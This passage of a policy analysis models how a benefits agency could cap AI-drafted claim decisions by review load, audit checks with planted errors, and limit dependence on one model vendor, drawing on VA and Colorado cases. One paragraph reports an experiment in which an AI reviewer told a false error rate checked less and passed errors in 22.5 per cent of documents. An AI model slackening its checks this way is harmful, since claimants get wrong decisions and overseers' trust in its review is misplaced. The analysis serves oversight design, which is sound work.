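If careful checks catch 30 per cent of errors, giving AI a 60 per cent share of claims leads to only 400 fewer errors than giving it 40 per cent. If they catch less than 25 per cent, a checked draft is wrong more often than a caseworker's decision, so moving more claims to AI adds errors. The 25 per cent threshold depends on caseworkers being as accurate as the example assumes. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite estimates that 20 to 40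 per cent of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system are wrong. If the agency's caseworkers got more than 4 per cent of decisions wrong, even unchecked AI drafts would be more accurate.

The answer also depends on how much worse a hurried check is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a steady search in which each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. On that curve, if a 15-minute check catches 80 per cent of errors, a ten-minute check catches about 66 per cent. The total at a 90 per cent share is then about 15,300, and the agency would make fewer errors with no limit than with a limit at a load of 1. The two options would lead to the same number of errors if a ten-minute check caught about 62 per cent.

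Lijo's curve may overstate how well short checks work, because a reviewer might need the first few minutes to read the claim. Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their mistakes seemed larger under pressure. The agency should test checks of both lengths with planted errors before it settles on a number.

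It should also tell reviewers how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3 per cent of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30 per cent. The reviewer checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of documents, but in none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but a supplier's claims about accuracy could easily have the same effect on them.

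### If checks take more or less time

If a careful check takes 20 minutes, the load reaches 1 at a 45 per cent share, with 20,100 errors. If it takes 10 minutes and still catches 80 per cent, the load reaches 1 at 90 per cent, with 10,200 errors. A fixed cap on the share would be wrong in at least one of these cases, but a limit on the load adjusts to both.

Better tools might shorten the check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review requests for court rulings against defendants who have not responded. Reviewers who used it were more accurate and finished 24 to 34 per cent faster. The same saving would cut the agency's careful check to between 9.9 and 11.4 minutes, and nearly every office could then use AI.

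The agency would have to time the checks itself, though, because staff may like a tool that saves them no time. In a randomised trial in Colorado, Magesh and colleagues gave eight unemployment-insurance adjudicators an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Dependence on one provider

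Suppose the offices buy their AI from five vendors in equal shares, and four of the vendors resell the same model. The concentration index is 2,000 by vendor and 6,800 by model. The agency can measure the second figure only if its contracts require vendors to name the model. The index is also easy to game, because an office can improve its reported position by signing a backup contract it never uses.

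The index also doesn't track how long an interruption lasts. At a 60 per cent share and 250 working days a year, the shared model drafts 1,920 decisions a day. In a 20-day outage, 38,400 claims have to wait if the offices cannot replace the model, but only 3,840 if they can switch in two days. An unannounced drill directly measures how long switching takes, and managers can't pass it with a contract alone.

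The agency must also count work that depends on AI even when AI doesn't draft the decision. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a tool called Automated Decision Support gathers and summarises evidence, and a claims processor then decides. The War Horse reports that the tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. It quotes a former official as saying that assembling and understanding evidence took up about 86 per cent of the time a claim was pending. If the tool failed, the work could slow badly.

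Colorado reduced its dependence by using open models in a cloud environment that the state controlled. A developer could not switch those models off remotely, but the state still depended on its cloud.

### Staff cuts

At 40 minutes a claim and 1,600 working hours a year, a 60 per cent share frees about 250 caseworker posts. Like the permit service, the agency can count the posts it cuts but can't easily prove how many it would have cut anyway. It can also avoid layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The number of jobs lost is a poor guide to how claimants are harmed, because errors depend on who remains to decide and check claims.

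Cutting reviewers does the most damage. If the agency lost 15 per cent of its reviewer hours, the load at a 60 per cent share would rise from 1 to 1.18. To bring it back to 1, the agency would have to return 90,000 claims to caseworkers, and total errors would rise to 18,780.

The VA's benefits administration has lost 15 per cent of its workforce under the current administration, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). Attorneys at the VA's separate appeals board also face higher quotas, and 93 per cent of those who answered a union survey said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The VA says its accuracy has improved.

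The agency could instead retrain about 63 of the 250 caseworkers as reviewers. They would have 100,000 hours, enough to check all 400,000 claims that caseworkers still decide. If they caught the same proportion of errors as the existing reviewers, total errors would fall from 16,800 to 7,200, far below the total at any of the three AI shares. The agency could still cut about 187 posts.

The agency should choose experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

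### The rule

The agency's board could adopt this rule:

| Quantity | Number | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review load | 0.40 | The board votes in public on whether adoption may continue, and on hiring reviewers |
| Review load | 0.85 | No more claims move to AI |
| Planted errors caught in careful checks | Below 75% in a quarter | The auditor finds a longer check that works and recalculates the load |
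| Time to switch provider in a drill | More than two working days | The office gives no more work to that provider until it passes |
| Caseworkers who can decide a claim unaided | 210 | The agency replaces everyone who leaves |

The auditor calculates the load by counting every AI draft, even if the office calls it "decision support", and counts only the time reviewers actually have for checking.

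Each new office adds 0.075 to the load. If one office joins every month and new reviewers take six months to hire and train, the load rises by 0.45 in that time. Starting a review when the load reaches 0.40 therefore leaves just enough time to add reviewers before the load reaches the cap. Eleven offices fit under the cap. Caseworkers then decide 505,000 claims, which takes about 210 people. Reviewers have 26,250 hours left for checking caseworkers' decisions, and they can postpone those checks in a busy week. Total errors come to about 16,600.

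The auditor plants 400 errors every quarter. If reviewers actually catch 80 per cent of errors, the measured rate will fall below 75 per cent by chance less than once in a hundred quarters. If a careful check takes 18 minutes, the load with eleven offices rises from 0.83 to 0.99. The agency then has six months to add reviewers or return claims to caseworkers.

Managers will ask to exempt simple claims from checking. Lijo gives a formula for how many audited drafts in a row must be free of errors to show that the error rate is low. After careful checking, 0.8 per cent of drafts are still wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate for a type of claim is below that, the auditor needs about 375 error-free drafts of that type in a row.

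The auditor should come from outside the agency and apply the same standard to AI and to people. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample from about 8,100 automated grants of survivors' benefits. It estimated that at least 2 per cent of the grants led to improper payments, while nearly all had some legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete list of evidence. The VA's own checklist for automated decisions was less rigorous than the one for other claims and did not cover many of these defects. The agency's rule should count a wrong outcome or amount as an error and report other defects separately.

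The agency must also count errors by claim. GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the VA's accuracy is 93.95 per cent, counted by issue, while NOTUS reports that about 83 per cent of claims are free of error. Both figures could be true of the same work, since a claim with three independent issues, each with a 93.95 per cent chance of being right, has about an 83 per cent chance of being entirely right.

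The auditor should start counting errors before the first office adopts AI. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), VA employees describe an automated tool whose mistakes can lead to benefits being delayed or denied. *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that VA officials told lawmakers more use of AI had not brought more errors, which Democrats disputed. An independent count from before and after adoption would give both sides figures they could check.

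### What the rule would still miss

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one type of claim. MeriTalk reports that the VA's automation handled 90 per cent of burial allowances correctly but mishandled 79 per cent of claims for transporting veterans' remains. If the benefits agency's AI mishandled 79 per cent of 10,000 claims of one type and 2.7 per cent of the rest, its error rate across all 600,000 drafts would still be only 4 per cent. Reporting results by claim type would help, but 400 planted errors a quarter are too few to test every rare type.

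Reviewers will also miss some errors however long they look at a draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in the text of a legal draft shows what it leaves out, and the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. The auditor can plant omissions and have people decide a sample of claims from scratch. Even that won't reveal income that a claimant never reported, or people who gave up before they applied.

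The rule doesn't limit how long people wait, either. The VA reduced its backlog of claims older than 125 days from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000. New staff, overtime and automation all contributed. If the agency's cap leaves caseworkers with 505,000 claims and they can't keep up, claimants will wait longer for money they are owed while every figure in the rule stays within its limit.
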